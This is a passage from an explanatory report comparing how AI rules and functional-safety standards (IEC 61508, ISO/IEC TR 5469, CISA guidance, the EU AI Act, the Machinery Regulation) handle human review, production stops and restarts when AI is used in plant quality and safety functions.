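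Companies that use AI have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amended Act doesn't require any particular level of understanding, so a training course might satisfy this duty even if nobody checks whether the brake reviewer can recognise a pore in the new alloy.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Functional safety concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent injury, such as the controller that cuts a furnace's power. The main standard, IEC 61508, predates current AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how to use AI and functional safety together. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a plant to meet or a certifier to test against.

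The report considers how the AI affects the safety function and how well existing methods can assure it. It puts AI technologies in three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for Class III. In the furnace example, a verified controller cuts the power before the AI can cause overheating, so the plant has to prove that this cutoff works but doesn't have to prove that the AI is safe.

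Plants prefer that arrangement because these standards are strict. Under IEC 61508, a safety function at safety integrity level 2 that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. A model would need 299 correct responses in a row to support that with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to set requirements on this subject, but ISO and IEC were still developing it in 2025. A plant should check whether they have published it before accepting a supplier's claim to comply. CISA warns in its guidance that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure demands, and that current AI standards mostly suit office IT.

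### Five questions for each document

The next table compares the documents that make demands or recommendations. It leaves out TR 5469, which only informs.

| | Who sets the cut-off? | When must people review? | Who checks the reviewers, and how? | When must production stop? | What permits a return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | The medicine maker | Depends on risk and testing; possibly every output | The company monitors training and consistency | No rule | Evaluation of any change, then a retest or a full justification for skipping it |
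| CISA guidance | The plant | At intervention points, especially in direct control | The plant trains them; no performance test | No rule for production; the AI hands over below a threshold | No exit test |
| US drug rules | The medicine maker | Before each batch goes out | The company ensures education, training and experience | No rule for drift; an unapproved batch can't go out | The quality unit's approval |
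| EU AI Act, high-risk | The provider | When oversight requires it; no fixed rate | The user assigns competent people; no performance test | No rule for production; the user suspends a dangerous system | A new assessment after a substantial modification |
| Machinery Regulation | The machine's manufacturer | No rule for product decisions | No rule | A control fault must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must work | Resetting the emergency stop permits a restart but must not cause one |

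None of these documents sets a numerical confidence cut-off, which is sensible because the right number depends on each plant's costs. It would be more useful to require evidence about what the model accepts, such as a random audit with a stated error limit.

The last column is the weakest. Annex 22 requires a company to consider a retest when something changes, but not when drift appears without a known cause. The older rules are better here. ISO 2859-1 specifies how many good lots end tightened inspection, and a car maker's reaction plan can require containment after a failed check. A brake plant's customer could write both requirements into the supply contract, along with the drift flag that starts the fallback and the audit that ends it. Those terms would bind the plant long before any of the EU's high-risk duties apply.
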